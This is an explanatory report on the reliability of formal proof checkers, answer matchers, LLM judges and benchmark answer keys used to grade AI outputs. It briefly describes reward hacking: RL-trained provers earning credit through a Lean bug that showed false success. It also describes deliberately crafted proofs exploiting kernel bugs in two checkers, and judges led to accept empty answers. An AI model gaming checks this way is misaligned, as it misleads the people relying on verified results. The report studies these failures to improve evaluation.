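On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that repeatedly halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding one, always leads to 1. According to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, the disproof passed both Lean and nanoda, an independent checker. It relied on a bug in how Lean's kernel handled certain nested data types. According to the developers' account, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small example and reported it on July 28, and the developers pushed a fix an hour later.

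Nanoda didn't have this bug, but according to the Lean (2026) release notes for version 4.32.2, Kumar had combined it with an unrelated bug in nanoda. Such combinations limit how much a second checker can add. If two kernels each accepted one bad proof in a thousand, independently of each other, both would accept only about one in a million. But someone who knows a bug in each kernel can write a proof that passes both every time.

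Six days earlier, the developers had fixed a less dangerous bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. A Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean processes the file, and this bug let such a program make a kernel running in the same process accept a bad proof. A malicious program could already do this in more direct ways, according to the Lean (2026) notes for version 4.32.1. The defence is to export the finished proof as plain data and check it separately. The bug didn't affect comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs.

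Breitner (2026), who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* that people found very few soundness bugs for many years, then found more in a short spike in 2026, once AI models became good at looking for them. Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug unless asked to. A public comparison now includes 36 checkers. Writing a new checker can expose bugs, as writing *Lean4Lean* (2024) did in Lean's kernel. Breitner's own checker, con-leche, has a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it can't accept a false proof.

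### Axioms, unfinished steps and false success messages

Lean accepts axioms without proof. Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics, relies on three standard ones, and Lean can list every axiom that a theorem uses. If a proof uses a false axiom, it can pass the kernel's check without showing that the theorem is true. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) states the classification of finite simple groups in Lean and "proves" it with an axiom that proves any statement. Van Doorn did this openly, to state the theorem without its enormous proof. An unfinished step, which Lean users mark "sorry", has a similar effect, but Lean normally prints a warning.

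In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a bug could bypass that warning, so the tactic "apply?" could report success even though no finished theorem had passed the kernel's ordinary check. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found this fault in at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs. They warn that models trained by reinforcement learning will find any loophole that earns a reward. This is compatible with Breitner's observation, because training can reinforce an accidental false success even if no agent intends to cheat.

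Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows that Lean 4.33.1 displayed a bogus proof of the theorem as "checked". A success message is therefore weaker evidence than a separate kernel's check of the exported proof.

### A theorem about nothing

All of these faults can lead someone to believe that Lean has verified a proof when the proof is bad. A formal statement can also have a perfectly good proof and still be useless. Suppose a theorem is about an endless sequence of letters, and N is meant to be the length of its shortest repeating block. Someone might translate the assumptions like this:

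- N is greater than 0, and the sequence repeats every N places.
- For every natural number M smaller than N, the sequence does not repeat every M places.

Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so M can be 0. Every sequence repeats every 0 places, because moving 0 places leaves you at the same letter. But the second assumption rules this out, because 0 is smaller than N. No sequence can meet both assumptions, so a model can prove the theorem in a few lines whatever its conclusion, even that 1 equals 2. Requiring M to be at least 1 fixes the statement.

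Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a condition of this kind in an earlier version of CombiBench, a benchmark of 100 combinatorics problems. The kernel correctly accepts the short proof, since it establishes the formal statement. But counting that proof as a solution to the combinatorics problem is a false accept.

### Faults in five benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 released versions of five benchmarks, with about 10,000 problems in total. Many of the checks look for side effects of a Lean convention that gives every calculation an answer. Dividing by 0 gives 0, for example, and so does subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers. If the software can't prove that such a calculation is harmless in a given statement, it records a finding.

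The checks produced 4,833 findings, most of which are only warnings. When the researchers had a language model reread the warnings for ProverBench, one of the five benchmarks, it dismissed 35% of them and kept every one the researchers had confirmed as real. For 398 findings, the software established the fault with certainty, for example by finding a counterexample or proving that the assumptions contradict each other. Half of the 398 are axioms in ProverBench. If a problem file declares a claim as an axiom, a model can "prove" the claim by citing it.

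Neither total is an error rate, because several of the 13 versions contain the same problems. FormalMath, the largest benchmark, has 141 proven findings among 5,560 statements, so the checks proved a fault in at most 2.5% of them. This figure does not include statements that are true and sensible but differ from the original problem.

The faults push scores in both directions.

| Fault | Effect on scores |
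|---|---|
| Assumptions that contradict each other | Inflates: a trivial proof passes |
| Part of the problem missing from the statement | Inflates: the rest is easier to prove |
| The claim declared as an axiom | Inflates: a model can cite it |
| Software that reports success without a kernel check | Inflates: a bad proof counts |
| A false statement, from a bad translation or a bad source | Deflates: no valid proof exists |

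One ProverBench problem was already wrong in its ordinary-language statement. It gives the whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x, but the source had swapped x and u. For example, the solution x = 0, y = 1 makes x + u√3 equal to √3, which is not a power of 2 + √3.

To measure the deflation, the researchers corrected 20 problems with proven faults. Two AI provers had solved none of the originals, which were unprovable. After the corrections, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. This small sample of only broken problems is weak evidence of how far a whole benchmark's score would move. Faults can also inflate scores. Provers did worse on ProofNet after people repaired statements that were weaker than the original problems. Inflation and deflation can partly cancel and leave a plausible score, as false accepts and false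 rejects can in a test suite.

Lean can confirm counterexamples and contradictions, so these are the easy part of such an audit. Deciding whether a formal statement matches the original problem is harder because it requires reading both. The researchers tested language models on this task with 92 problems whose labels were known, asking about six kinds of error in each. GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real. Given these figures and its overall accuracy of 54.6%, it must have raised a false alarm in about half of the cases where the error was absent. Its Youden index was therefore only about 0.4, on a set chosen partly because it contained known errors.

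*Checking the Checkers* describes a related weakness in a system that translates answers into formal statements and then proves them. Only 84.5% of the answers it accepts are right. Kernel bugs are rare, so the wrong answers more likely come from faulty translations. People may be better than AI at spotting such faults. Testa (2026), in *Maintaining a Large Formalization Project 2*, observes that humans tend to notice quickly when a definition drifts from its intended meaning, while AI agents are less aware of context.

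### What the large proofs of 2026 establish

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a Lean proof of it in 11 days, with 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code. The agents' platform checked each theorem separately and assumed the theorems it depended on. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* explains that the team therefore recompiled everything as a single project. The build would have failed if the proof had contained an unfinished step or any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones. Comparator also replayed the whole proof through Lean's kernel, and nanoda accepted it too.

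Those steps checked the proof. To check the meaning of the proved statement, the team started from a human-written, one-line goal. They used comparator to confirm that the proved statement was identical to one in a reference file that imports only Mathlib, and they also derived Mathlib's own version of the theorem from the proved statement. Someone still has to read the reference file to check its meaning, since comparator only matches one formal statement with another. Comparator's documentation on Reservoir, Lean's package index, warns about definitions that differ from what the reader expects.

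The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is easy to check because it uses only whole numbers, addition and powers. Nobody has to read the proof's 13 million lines to know what they prove. If the agents had defined some advanced concept oddly and the final theorem still followed, it would still be Fermat's theorem. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate project to formalize the theorem, reviewed the result and confirms in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* that it proves the theorem with no assumptions beyond the axioms of mathematics.

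Several intermediate theorems carry the names of famous results, such as Ribet's theorem, but cover only the special cases that the proof needs, and the project's documentation warns against citing them as the general theorems. The agents also reviewed one another's statements before trying to prove them. One agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only argued about. Such a mistake can waste effort, but it can't make the final theorem false, because the kernel would reject any proof of the false lemma.

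The statement of the classification of finite simple groups is harder to read. A group describes the symmetries of something, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same, and simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The classification places every finite simple group in one of 18 infinite families or among 26 exceptions. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a Lean proof of about 43.1 million lines. Van Doorn's version of the statement takes only a few lines, but it relies on large definitions of these groups, and those definitions are part of what the theorem means.

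A completed proof checks only that such definitions are not too narrow. If one of them left out a real simple group, the theorem would be false and the proof would fail. If one were too broad, the theorem would be easier to prove and the kernel would still accept the proof. Group theorists can rule out this second error by reading the definitions. The long proof also gives some indirect evidence against it, because the proof uses many known facts about these groups, and a badly wrong definition would probably contradict some of them.

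Comparing the Lean code with the literature exposed mistakes in the literature. Axiom lists 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record, along with many minor errors. According to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), the most serious was in a 1986 proof by Walter, where a claim fails for the group PSL₂(49). Axiom worked with the group theorists Lyons and Solomon on a new theorem to fill the gap. Human readers had missed the error for about 40 years, so the kernel was the better reference standard for whether each step follows.

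When Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it within a day. Mathlib already contained the statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. Two independent tools matched this statement to the theorem Alpöge had proved. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that all 175,187 of the proof's files passed a replay through Lean's kernel and that other checkers also accepted the proof.

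OpenAI's proof of the first part of the Yang–Mills problem, which puts a central theory of particle physics on a firm mathematical footing, took longer to confirm. OpenAI announced it on October 26 and asked five outside physicists to assess it. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they said they were satisfied on November 10, after checking that about a million lines of Lean code corresponded to the problem. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, and they didn't need to, because Lean had checked the logic. The reference standard for the logic was therefore a kernel, which is close to perfect at that task, but the reference standard for whether the code matched the problem was the judgment of five people, whose error rate a kernel can't measure.

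## Measurements of graders and answer keys

Most AI answers come with neither a formal proof nor a test suite, so someone has to compare them with an answer key, or a person or language model has to judge them. All of these methods accept some wrong answers and reject some correct ones, but each tends to make one of these mistakes more often.

### Answer matching

Rule-based answer matchers can mark a right answer wrong if it is written differently from the key. One maths problem asks at how many points the diagonals of a polygon with n sides cross. The key gives "n choose 4", the number of ways to pick four corners. A model answered n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24, which is the same number, but a matcher marked it wrong. On another problem, the matcher marked 45° wrong because the key had π/4, the same angle in radians.

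*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the source of both examples, tested three popular matchers on answers by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open-weight reasoning model. The problems came from four maths collections and one general science collection. GPT-4o compared each answer with the key, and its verdicts served as the reference standard. On 1,000 examples, they agreed closely with those of two human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

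| Right answers rejected | Maths, average | Hardest maths collection | General science |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERL matcher | 14% | 22% | 65% |
| Qwen-Math matcher | 8% | 14% | 42% |
| Hugging Face matcher | 7% | 12% | 53% |

Of the answers the matchers accepted, about 99% or more were correct in maths and at least 98% in science. The matchers rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which Huang and colleagues attribute to complex problems that only those models can solve. A matcher like this will therefore understate how much better the stronger models are.

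*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure, 38.5%, but it is a share of the rejected answers, not of the right ones. A model answered more than 250,000 maths problems four times each. Two LLM judges checked 226,000 properly formatted answers that a matcher had rejected, and agreed that 87,000 were right. The researchers read 200 of the 87,000 and found only one mistake. Out of roughly a million answers, at most about 774,000 can have passed. Adding the 87,000 gives at most about 861,000 right answers, so the false reject rate was at least about 10%, which fits the 7% to 14% in the table.

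The share of rejections that are mistaken also depends on how good the model is, since a weak model produces more wrong answers for the matcher to reject. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) sent a random sample of a small model's rejected answers to the judge that Xu and colleagues had built. The judge overturned 23% of these rejections in one training run and 27% in another.

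A matcher's settings also affect how many correct answers it accepts. *Checking the Checkers* describes an audit in which four configurations of common maths matchers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, which were all mathematically identical to the key. The audit also found a rule that falsely accepts answers that are off by one whenever the correct number is 10,000 or more.

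### A ranking reversed by brackets

Models format their answers differently in different languages, which can change their scores under a strict matcher. In *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR*, Zhou, Jiang and Zhou (2026) had three models answer 80 school maths problems eight times each in English, Japanese and Chinese. The checker was exact text matching. The reference standard was a more tolerant program that converts different ways of writing a number into one form before comparing answers.

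Exact matching accepted no wrong answers, but it rejected 64% of Qwen3-8B's right answers in Japanese, compared with 12% in English and 7% in Chinese. Of the 308 right Japanese answers it rejected, 307 had the number in angle brackets. Llama-3.1-8B did much worse on the Japanese problems, but exact matching rejected few of its right answers.

| Japanese problems | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
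| True accuracy | 75% | 47% |
| Right answers rejected | 64% | 9% |
| Accuracy by exact matching | 27% | 43% |

The last row can be calculated from the first two because there were no false accepts. Qwen3-8B is actually 28 points better, but the checker scores it 16 points worse. A pair of brackets caused this reversal, which can happen when a checker's error rates differ between two models.

In an earlier test on a prepared set of answers, with the same variations in format for each language, the matcher was wrong about 71% of the time in all three languages. This showed that exact matching was inaccurate, but not that it would be especially inaccurate for one model in Japanese.

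### LLM judges

LLM judges usually err in the other direction. According to *Checking the Checkers*, Cai and colleagues found that an LLM judge passed 33.6% of wrong answers and failed 16.2% of right ones on the maths benchmark MATH-500. A rule-based matcher on the same benchmark passed no wrong answers and failed 10.4% of right ones. The Youden index is therefore about 0.50 for the judge and about 0.90 for the matcher. The judge would overstate the score of any model that is right less than 67% of the time, while the matcher would understate every model's score.

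Giving a judge the answer key removes most of this leniency. Huang and colleagues showed general language models only the key and the extracted answer, and asked whether the two were equivalent. In the four maths collections, between 94% and 99.7% of the answers these judges passed were right. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, did almost as well as the Hugging Face matcher. The GPT-4o reference may slightly overstate the judges' accuracy, because GPT-4o could share some of their mistakes, but comparing two expressions is clearly much easier than deciding whether a solution is correct.

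The same judge looks much weaker as a second check, when the Hugging Face matcher has already handled the easy cases. Among answers the matcher had rejected, Qwen2.5-7B passed only 51% of the correct ones on average, compared with 88% to 95% when it judged all answers. About 16% of the answers it passed as a second check were wrong.

Some judges are too strict. *Checking the Checkers* mentions AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score maths solutions, which accepts only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejects 39.2% of right ones. The wrong answers in that test were artificially corrupted, so they may have been easier to spot than a model's natural mistakes.

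Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, asked three LLM judges to find the first faulty step in maths solutions that human annotators had verified as correct throughout. The judges reported errors in 18.5%, 23.2% and 69.1% of these solutions. The researchers picked models that responded to how they framed the task, and turned off the models' reasoning, so these judges aren't typical. A judge asked to find an error may also be more likely to report one than a judge asked for a grade.

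The error rates also depended on what came earlier in the conversation. When a judge had already checked and repaired a different solution, it reported errors in fewer of the correct solutions than it did after an unrelated exchange of the same length. The drops were 4.0, 3.6 and 8.8 points. The judges became less likely to report an error, but not detectably better at telling good solutions from bad ones. An error rate measured in fresh conversations may therefore not hold in a longer pipeline.

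The human reference was also imperfect here. In a hand check of 50 of these false alarms, 82% were simply wrong, but a few of the others may have been real faults that the annotators had missed.

Some judges can even be led to accept an empty answer.

### Stronger models, harder problems

Without a key, a judge has to work out whether an answer is right, and its accuracy depends on which model wrote the answer. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers to more than 4,400 problems in maths, general knowledge and logical reasoning. In maths, Qwen2.5-72B's false accept rate was 32% on answers by Llama-3.1-8B but 83% on those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Even if it accepted every right answer by Qwen3-32B, its J on that model's answers would be only 0.17, which makes its verdicts nearly useless for scoring that model.

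In the wrong solutions the researchers examined, weak models often contradict themselves or make other mistakes that are easy to see. Stronger models tend to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it, so the result reads like a good solution.

Part of the drop could come from the reference standard. In maths, an answer matcher backed up by an LLM decided which answers were wrong. If it rejected a correct answer that the judge passed, this counted as a false accept by the judge. Correct answers rejected by the matcher would make up a larger share of a strong model's "wrong" answers, because a strong model makes fewer real errors. But the judges also caught fewer of the stronger models' errors on multiple-choice questions, where matching is easy, so the reference standard can't explain the whole drop.

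Problem difficulty mainly affects false rejects. *Checking the Checkers* reports a false reject rate of 49% on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest. Judges often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, which is unreliable when they can't solve it. In 39% of the false rejects on hard problems, the judge had made a mistake in its own solution. As judges became more capable, their accuracy on hard maths problems levelled off at around 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

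Together, these results suggest that a judge is least reliable on hard problems and on models stronger than itself, which is where people most want to use it. The models in this study are now old, but people also use newer judges to grade newer models, so the pattern may still hold.

Models that judge AI agents have a similar weakness. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) tested how well they could tell from screenshots and a record of actions whether an agent had done its task, such as putting the cheapest opaque phone case in a shopping cart. Some judges detected only 50% of failures, and sometimes produced justifications for flawed runs. The problem grew as the agent became more capable relative to the judge, and was worse when the judge had to answer only "success" or "failure".

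Andrade and colleagues first had to repair their reference standard. One of the benchmarks, VisualWebArena, grades agents with scripts, and some of these had bugs or required things the task didn't ask for. The researchers also fixed faults in the simulated websites. A run that ends on a "page not found" error is easy to recognize as a failure, so a test full of such runs would make any judge look accurate.

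Failure detection rose by up to 25 points when the judge described what a successful run should look like before seeing and grading the agent's run.

### Nine judges, two votes

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which nine leading LLM judges carried about two effective votes, meaning that they were worth roughly two independent judges. A common formula for this is

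effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. By this formula, nine judges are worth two votes when r is about 0.44.

Suppose each judge is wrong in 20% of cases. If their errors were independent, a majority of the nine would be wrong only 2% of the time. A correlation of 0.44 would arise, for example, if all nine gave the same verdict in 44% of cases, still wrong 20% of the time, and judged independently in the rest. The majority would then be wrong about 10% of the time, and about 17% of unanimous verdicts would be wrong, compared with 20% of a single judge's verdicts. Real judges won't follow this model exactly, but correlated errors can make nine agreeing verdicts weak evidence.

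Answer matchers have a similar problem. If a matcher rejects one right answer to a question because of its format, it will often reject other right answers to that question. *Checking the Checkers* reports a correlation of 0.53 between such failures across eight answers to the same question, although some of this may come from the question's difficulty. By the formula above, those eight answers give about as much information on the matcher's error rate as 1.7 independent ones. At that rate, an audit of 8,000 answers to 1,000 questions would give about as much information as 1,700 independent answers.

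### People and their answer keys

People supply the reference standard for many of these measurements, and they also make mistakes. According to *Checking the Checkers*, about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a large collection of human verdicts on the individual steps of maths solutions, are wrong. In another study it covers, researchers collected a model's answers that had been marked wrong to build deliberately bad training data, but 16.4% of them were right and had been mismarked because of incomplete keys or failed matching. Human error rates can also change with the model. Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that training a model on human approval made people accept more of its wrong answers.

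POPE, a benchmark that tests whether image-reading models report objects that aren't there, shows how much a faulty answer key can matter. Its questions include "Is there a motorcycle in the image?", and its answers come from MSCOCO, a photo collection in which annotators had marked 80 kinds of object. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people relabel all 500 of the benchmark's images and agree on each answer.

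| | Key was wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with the answer "yes" | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| Questions with the answer "no" | 1.7% | 4.3% |

The wrong "yes" answers mostly involve similar objects, such as a scooter marked as a motorcycle or parsley marked as broccoli. The wrong "no" answers come from things that are easy to miss, such as a person in the background. The ambiguous cases depend on definitions, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear, and the original annotators labeled them inconsistently. Neuhaus and Hein removed the ambiguous questions and corrected the wrong answers.

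Most of the mistakes in the old key were wrong "yes" answers, so it favoured models that often answer "yes". A model that correctly answered "no" for the scooter image lost a point. The table shows how four of the 17 tested models rank on F1, POPE's main measure, which combines sensitivity with the share of "yes" answers that are correct.

| Model | Share of "yes" answers, old key | Old rank | New rank |
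|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54% | 1 | 10 |
| Ovis2-4B | 46% | 3 | 1 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 44% | 12 | 2 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 41% | 14 | 4 |

Some of this reshuffling occurs because F1 depends on the share of questions whose answer is "yes". The relabelling cut that share from 50% to about 43%, which hurts models that say yes too often. The Youden index (J) doesn't depend on the share, so it gives a cleaner comparison. With the presence of an object as the positive case, the two InternVL models in the table both had a J of 0.79 on the old key. On the new key, the 26B model has 0.85 and the 78B model 0.89. If the old key's mistakes had been independent of the models' mistakes, they would have lowered both figures by the same proportion. More likely, the 26B model shared more of the key's mistakes than the 78B model did.

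The old key also undercounted the errors that POPE is meant to measure. In the version of the benchmark with randomly chosen absent objects, InternVL2.5-26B appeared to report 60 objects that weren't there, but the corrected labels raised the count to 111. Rechecking only the answers marked wrong would have missed the extra cases, because in those the model's answers had matched the old key.

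## Evaluations that rechecked only some outputs

Evaluators often recheck only the outputs that look suspicious, usually the ones marked wrong, and this can change which model scores higher. *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (Yang and Hou, 2026) documents such a reversal in enough detail to trace its causes.

### A reversal on MATH

Yang and Hou gave 150 problems from the MATH benchmark to three Qwen models and two DeepSeek models, with a limit of 2,048 tokens (pieces of words) per response. A rule-based scorer put the DeepSeek models 7.89 points behind the Qwen models on average. Yang and Hou suspected false rejects, so they sent failed answers to three LLM judges. The judges received the problem, the answer key and the model's answer, but not the model's name. When a rechecked answer counted as correct only if all three judges passed it, the DeepSeek models were 6.89 points ahead.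 The 95% intervals for both differences exclude zero.

The judges graded 70 of DeepSeek's 75 failures (93.3%) but only 24 of Qwen's 77 (31.2%). The details don't support this difference as the explanation for the reversal. Most of the table below comes from the paper, and the number of overturned failures is calculated from the paper's other figures.

| | Qwen | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 450 | 300 |
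| Passed by the scorer | 373 | 225 |
| Cut off before a final answer | 49 | 5 |
| Other failures | 28 | 70 |
| Failures rechecked | 24 | 70 |
| Failures overturned | 13 | 53 |
| Score before the recheck | 82.9% | 75.0% |
| Score after the recheck | 85.8% | 92.7% |

Of the 53 Qwen failures that the judges never graded, 49 had hit the token limit without giving a final answer, so the judges could not have overturned them. If the other four had all been right, DeepSeek's lead would have shrunk only to 6 points. The main cause was the scorer, which, if the judges were right, had marked wrong 19% of DeepSeek's right answers (53 of 278) and about 3% of Qwen's (13 of 386).

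Nobody rechecked the answers that the scorer had passed. If none of Qwen's passes were false accepts, about 21 of DeepSeek's 225 would have to be for its lead to disappear. That is unlikely, because rule-based maths scorers rarely accept wrong answers. Errors by the judges are a bigger concern. The judges graded all 100 control answers correctly, but those were clear cases, and language models can make the same mistakes as each other. Yang and Hou had no human verdicts to compare with the judges' verdicts.

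Yang and Hou conclude that which answers are rechecked, and how the judges' votes are combined, can change a comparison between models. They don't conclude that the scorer alone caused the reversal, because the recheck covered the two families unequally. They also don't treat the revised scores as the models' true accuracy.

The results also do not show that the DeepSeek models are better at maths, because the token limit cut off 11% of Qwen's responses and less than 2% of DeepSeek's. Among the remaining responses, Qwen is ahead by 96% to 94%, although this comparison favours Qwen if the cut-off responses were to harder problems than average.

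### Two audits of SWE-bench Verified

Early in 2026, two organisations audited SWE-bench Verified. One looked at problems that a model often failed, and the other looked at patches that had passed.

| | OpenAI, February | METR, March |
|---|---|---|
| What people reviewed | 138 of the 500 problems | 265 AI patches, from 95 problems |
| How the sample was chosen | A model often failed the problem | The patch had passed the tests |
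| Who reviewed it | At least six engineers per problem | Four maintainers of three projects |
| Question | Are the tests and description sound? | Would you merge this patch? |
| Result | 59.4% of the problems flawed | Merge rates 24 points below test scores |

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. In 35.5% of them, the tests require a particular implementation. For example, one test imports a function called get_annotation, which the problem description doesn't mention, so a correct patch fails if it has no function of that name. In another 18.8%, the tests check for behaviour that the description leaves out. One such problem comes from a change to SymPy that fixed three bugs, and the tests cover all three, but the description mentions only one.

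If the engineers were right, at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%, are flawed. The 59.4% doesn't carry over to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI had picked the ones where flaws were most likely. The rate can depend heavily on which problems are checked. When Aggarwal and Hu had LLM judges look for overly strict tests in all 500 problems, the judges flagged 85% of the problems that none of the top 30 AI systems had solved, but only 5% of those that at least 90% of the systems had solved.

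METR sent patches that five AI models had written, and that had passed the tests, to maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx or pytest. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch, without being told whether a person or a model had written it. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches and accepted 68% of them, and METR divided every merge rate by that figure. After this adjustment, about half of the AI patches that had passed the tests would not have been merged. Maintainers rejected some patches for poor code quality, so a rejected patch isn't always a false accept, meaning code that passed the tests but doesn't work.

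METR counted every patch that failed the tests as rejected by maintainers, for two reasons. First, people had already screened the benchmark for tests that reject valid fixes. According to *RoboBugBench* (2026), this was the only direction of error that the screening measured. Second, maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches covering 27 problems and found a valid patch for only one of those problems (3.7%).

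OpenAI's audit badly weakens the first reason, because the screening had left in dozens of problems whose tests reject good patches. The second reason is weak but not refuted. One in 27 is compatible with a true rate from 0.1% to 19%, and METR notes that the 31 patches were not a random sample. A patch that fails an unfair test may also have a fault of its own, and maintainers turned down almost a third of the human patches, all of which pass the tests. Unfair tests could therefore be common even if maintainers would merge few of the failed patches.

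METR's figures also show how much the assumption could matter. About 44% of the AI patches in its sample failed the tests. If maintainers would have merged 3.7% of those, the gap between merge rates and test scores would shrink from 24 points to about 22. At 19% it would shrink to about 12, and at about 37% it would disappear. So METR's main conclusion, that test scores overstate how many patches maintainers would merge, would hold even with a fairly large error in the assumption, but the gap could be much smaller than 24 points.

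The two audits can't be combined into an overall error rate, even though one covers failures and the other covers passes. OpenAI counted problems and METR counted patches, and a problem with an unfair test may fail many correct patches or none. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in at least one case its reasoning used details it had memorized from the project's release notes. The two groups of reviewers also answered different questions. Neither audit estimates the share of correct patches that failed. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* similarly says that OpenAI's sample is useful for learning how tests go wrong but can't show how often they do.

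*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), a smaller study, rechecked both accepted and rejected patches. It uses 90 Django patches that had all passed the original tests. The stronger SWE-ABS tests by Yu and colleagues had rejected 60 of them and accepted 30. After a review of all 90, eight of the rejected patches turned out to be correct and three of the accepted ones incorrect, which left 35 correct patches. Reviewing only the rejected patches would have given a count of 38, and reviewing only the accepted ones would have given 27.

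Seven of the eight wrongly rejected patches failed because a test required some detail of the human fix. Yu and colleagues had already searched their new tests for this fault and corrected it in 53 problems, but they missed some cases.

### Benchmarks that keep what models get wrong

Some benchmarks are built only from items that current models get wrong. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of 2,500 difficult questions, this way. They tried each submitted question on leading models and rejected it if the models answered correctly. The remaining questions went through two stages of human review.

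A filter like this can't distinguish hard questions from questions with wrong keys. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong keys, and the models can answer 80% of the other 950. The filter removes 760 sound questions and leaves 190. It removes almost none of the 50 faulty ones, because a right answer doesn't match a wrong key. The share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 21%. If the models could answer 95% of the sound questions, only about 48 of those would be left, and more than half of the remaining keys would be wrong. The share of wrong keys keeps rising as models improve, unless reviewers catch the faulty keys afterwards.

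Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this effect on ImageNet, a collection of photos labelled by the object they show. Other researchers have relabelled its 50,000 validation images, so one can count the wrong labels a filter lets through.

| Images kept | Share with a wrong label |
|---|---|
| All images | 11.1% |
| Those that one standard classifier gets wrong | 28% |
| Those that all 66 classifiers get wrong | 61% |

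The strictest filter kept 1,892 images. These figures imply that it kept about 21% of the mislabelled images and less than 2% of the correctly labelled ones. Only 11% of the images it kept were correctly labelled pictures of a single object that no model recognised, which is what a benchmark builder would want. In CIFAR-10, a set of small images that are much easier to classify, less than 1% of the labels are wrong, but 7 of the 13 images kept by one strict filter were mislabelled.

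Benchmarks built from images that models misclassified vary in how many of their labels are wrong. ImageNet-Hard consists of images that one model failed to classify under 324 different crops, and 32% of those from ImageNet have no correct label among the accepted answers. ImageNet-A also began with a filter for failures, but Guo estimates that 10% of its labels are wrong, about the same as in ImageNet itself. That estimate rests on one person's labels for 140 images. The rate is probably lower in ImageNet-A because people went through its images after the filter and selected clear pictures of single objects.

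Guo also regraded models on ImageNet-Hard in two ways. Adding the right classes to the accepted answers, while still accepting the old labels, raised the best model's score from 62.5% to 70.5%. Accepting only classes that are really in the image raised it from 64.3% to 65.3%, on a slightly smaller set. The first method corrects false rejects but still gives the model credit for matching a wrong label. Under the second, 26% of the answers previously marked wrong became right and 13% of those previously marked right became wrong, and these changes almost cancelled out. Correcting only the failures would therefore have suggested that bad labels lowered the model's score by 8 points, when they really lowered it by about 1 point.

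### Rechecking Humanity's Last Exam

For *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), not just the ones that models failed. They confirmed 668, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the explanation that comes with the answer, so not all 1,143 revised questions had wrong answers. On the text-only questions where the experts had changed the question or the answer, models' scores rose by 30 to 40 percentage points, with GPT-5.2 going from 14% to 52%. Scores on the whole text-only set typically rose by 7 to 10 points.

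Models somewhat influenced which questions the experts checked most closely, because a question that several strong models failed could be sent back for another review. Like discrepant analysis in medicine, this procedure tends to miss cases where the models and the key share a mistake. The risk is smaller here because experts screened every question and didn't accept agreement among models as proof that the key was right. Zhai and colleagues studied only the published questions, so their figures can't be used to separate faults due to the filter from faults due to the difficulty of writing such questions.

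In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed only the HLE physics questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt in a separate set of runs. After 86 of the 202 physics questions were excluded as flawed, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%.

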